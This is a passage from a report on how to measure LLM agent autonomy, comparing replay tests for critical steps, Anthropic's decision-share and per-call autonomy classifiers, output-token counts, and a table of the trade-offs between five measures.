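Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, used a similar approach to train a small model for web research. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model proposed five alternative actions and scored them. The researchers substituted the promising ones for the original action and let the small model finish the run. If it now succeeded, they called the step critical. Scoring alone produced 4,126 training examples, but only 671 remained after this check, so most alternatives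 that looked better didn't make the run succeed. The researchers report that their method needs training examples from only 16% of steps.

That figure is not an estimate of how many steps are decisions. It comes only from failed runs, so it leaves out good choices where a worse one would have made the run fail. The test can also count steps where the choice made no difference, because one success is enough. Suppose the small model would succeed on 20% of attempts from a given point whatever it did next. If all five alternatives looked promising, the chance that at least one run succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, so the step would probably count as critical.

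He and colleagues used a stricter test and could not confirm any decisions. They estimated the effects of 190 steps or short stretches of steps, using 1,901 replays, typically eight from each point. About 5% of the effects were statistically significant, as expected from chance alone, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Eight replays can detect only very large effects. To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂ with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each option needs about

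$$n=\frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

replays. For 50% and 70%, this gives about 90 per option, or 180 in total. If each replay takes ten minutes, testing one possible decision takes 30 hours of agent time.

He and colleagues doubt that more replays would solve the problem. Differences between tasks explained 64% of the remaining variation in their replays, compared with 20% expected by chance, while the position of a step and the type of tool explained almost nothing. But mistakes in finding files are easy to correct, because an agent that opens the wrong file can open the right one next. Single steps may matter more when the agent changes a database or sends an email, though those steps are also harder to replay safely.

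Testing only the likeliest candidates saves effort. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a training method for coding agents that selects at most four steps per run by default. To choose them, it multiplies the model's uncertainty about each action by a weight that is lowest for reading files and highest for editing them. This method would skip most of the routine calls in the login repair. It would also skip the deletion of the index if the model was certain about it, because steps below a minimum uncertainty never qualify.

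Having a language model read the transcript and mark the decisions is far cheaper, but hindsight affects which steps it marks. He and colleagues asked a model to identify the step responsible for a run's outcome, once with the later steps visible and once without. In 59 of 70 runs, the model chose a later step when it could see what came afterwards, and the average shift was about half the length of the run. A labeller should therefore look for alternatives using only what the agent knew at the time. Replaying a small sample could then show how many of the labelled choices affected the outcome.

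### Who decides in Claude Code

Anthropic labelled decisions on a much larger scale, without replays, in its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier read each session, listed all the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

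The share of decisions Claude makes is a closer measure of autonomy than any duration, but Anthropic published only the shares, not the numbers of decisions. A session with two planning decisions and one with 50 can have the same share. The planning and execution shares also can't be combined into an overall share without those numbers. If a typical session had ten decisions of each kind, Claude would make three of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, or 55% of the total. If the classifier divided the same execution work into 40 decisions, Claude would make 32 of them, which would raise its overall share to 35 of 50, or 70%.

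The study also found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions. The number of actions therefore partly reflects who decides, but this twofold difference is small compared with the sevenfold difference between the two login repairs.

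Differences between users shrink when their work is comparable. Expert sessions had 2.4 times as many actions per prompt as novice sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the model and other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale added about 9% to actions per prompt, or about 41% from novice to expert.

All of this depends on how a model classifies the transcripts. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions. It also notes that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

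### Scoring single tool calls

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10, with higher scores when the agent appeared to be operating independently rather than following explicit instructions. The sample contained 998,481 calls made through Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build agents of all kinds. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

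| What the agent was doing | Average autonomy |
|---|---|
| Checking the health of a system at regular intervals | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 |
| Booking restaurants or making small changes to code | 3–4 |

The health checks score high because nobody requests each one, but a check may involve no decision if the system is running normally. An agent running such checks resembles the timer-driven agent in Jellyfish's data. An agent that deploys a bug fix on request has more explicit instructions but may face harder choices, such as whether to continue when one test fails. The scores therefore mostly reflect how closely a person directs the agent, not how much the agent decides.

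Claude scored the actions using its general judgement, because Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements, so adding up the scores in a run would not give a meaningful total. Anthropic also couldn't link the calls into sessions or see whether a person later reviewed the results, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

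The sample also over-represents agents that make many calls. An agent that finishes a job in 100 calls is 100 times as likely to appear as one that makes a single call, so repeated file edits count for more than a single important action. If both login repairs were in the data, the second would contribute nearly seven times as many scores as the first.

### Output tokens

A third option is to count the tokens the model writes. This count doesn't depend on server speed, and it gives less weight to trivial calls. Zhu and colleagues found a median of 214 output tokens per step, but many Codex steps that only wait for a command have about 40. At that rate, the 17 checks in the second login repair would add about 680 tokens, roughly as many as three median steps.

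Token counts depend heavily on whether they include input tokens. The June TraceLab logs contain 54.9 billion input tokens and only 187 million output tokens, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. A "total tokens" figure therefore mainly reflects the number of steps in a run and the length of the conversation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task between combinations of harness and model, although success rates in paired comparisons differed by at most eight percentage points. It links the gap to steps in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command.

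Counting only output tokens is still a poor measure of decisions, because models differ in how much they write. One agent may explain a one-line fix in a sentence, while another adds a plan, a summary and a page of documentation. In Anthropic's sessions, experts' prompts produced more than five times as many words as novices' prompts, a much wider gap than in the number of actions. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had to correct for long-windedness even when estimating human time, by telling its model to estimate how long a person would need to arrive at a design rather than how long they would need to write all the documentation the agent produced.

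Agents also tend to produce more tokens when they fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run had 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median solved run with the same model and harness. The benchmark's developers conclude that failing agents tend to keep going instead of giving up. Ranking those runs by output tokens would put many of the failures first.

### Five measures compared

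Anthropic's classifier already lists the decisions in a session, so the company could publish how many of them Claude makes in each turn, alongside the turn's duration. Readers would still need the other measures, because the count leaves out how much routine work the agent did.

| Measure | What it ignores | What inflates it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | What happened between start and stop | Slow servers, slow tests, unanswered questions | Two timestamps |
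| Active time | Whether the activity was useful or involved a choice | Slow generation, and slow tests if tool time counts as active | Timestamps for model calls, tool calls and waits for a person |
| Human-equivalent time | How long the agent ran and how many choices the user had already made | Timing people who don't know the code, generous estimates | Timed people, or estimates by a person or a model |
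| Tool calls | The size of each call and whether it involved a choice | Checks on running commands, failed edits, harnesses that split work into small calls | A log of calls |
| Labelled decisions | Routine work, and how much each decision matters | Dividing one choice into several, counting choices that made no difference | Full transcripts, a rule for what counts, labellers and a sample of replays |
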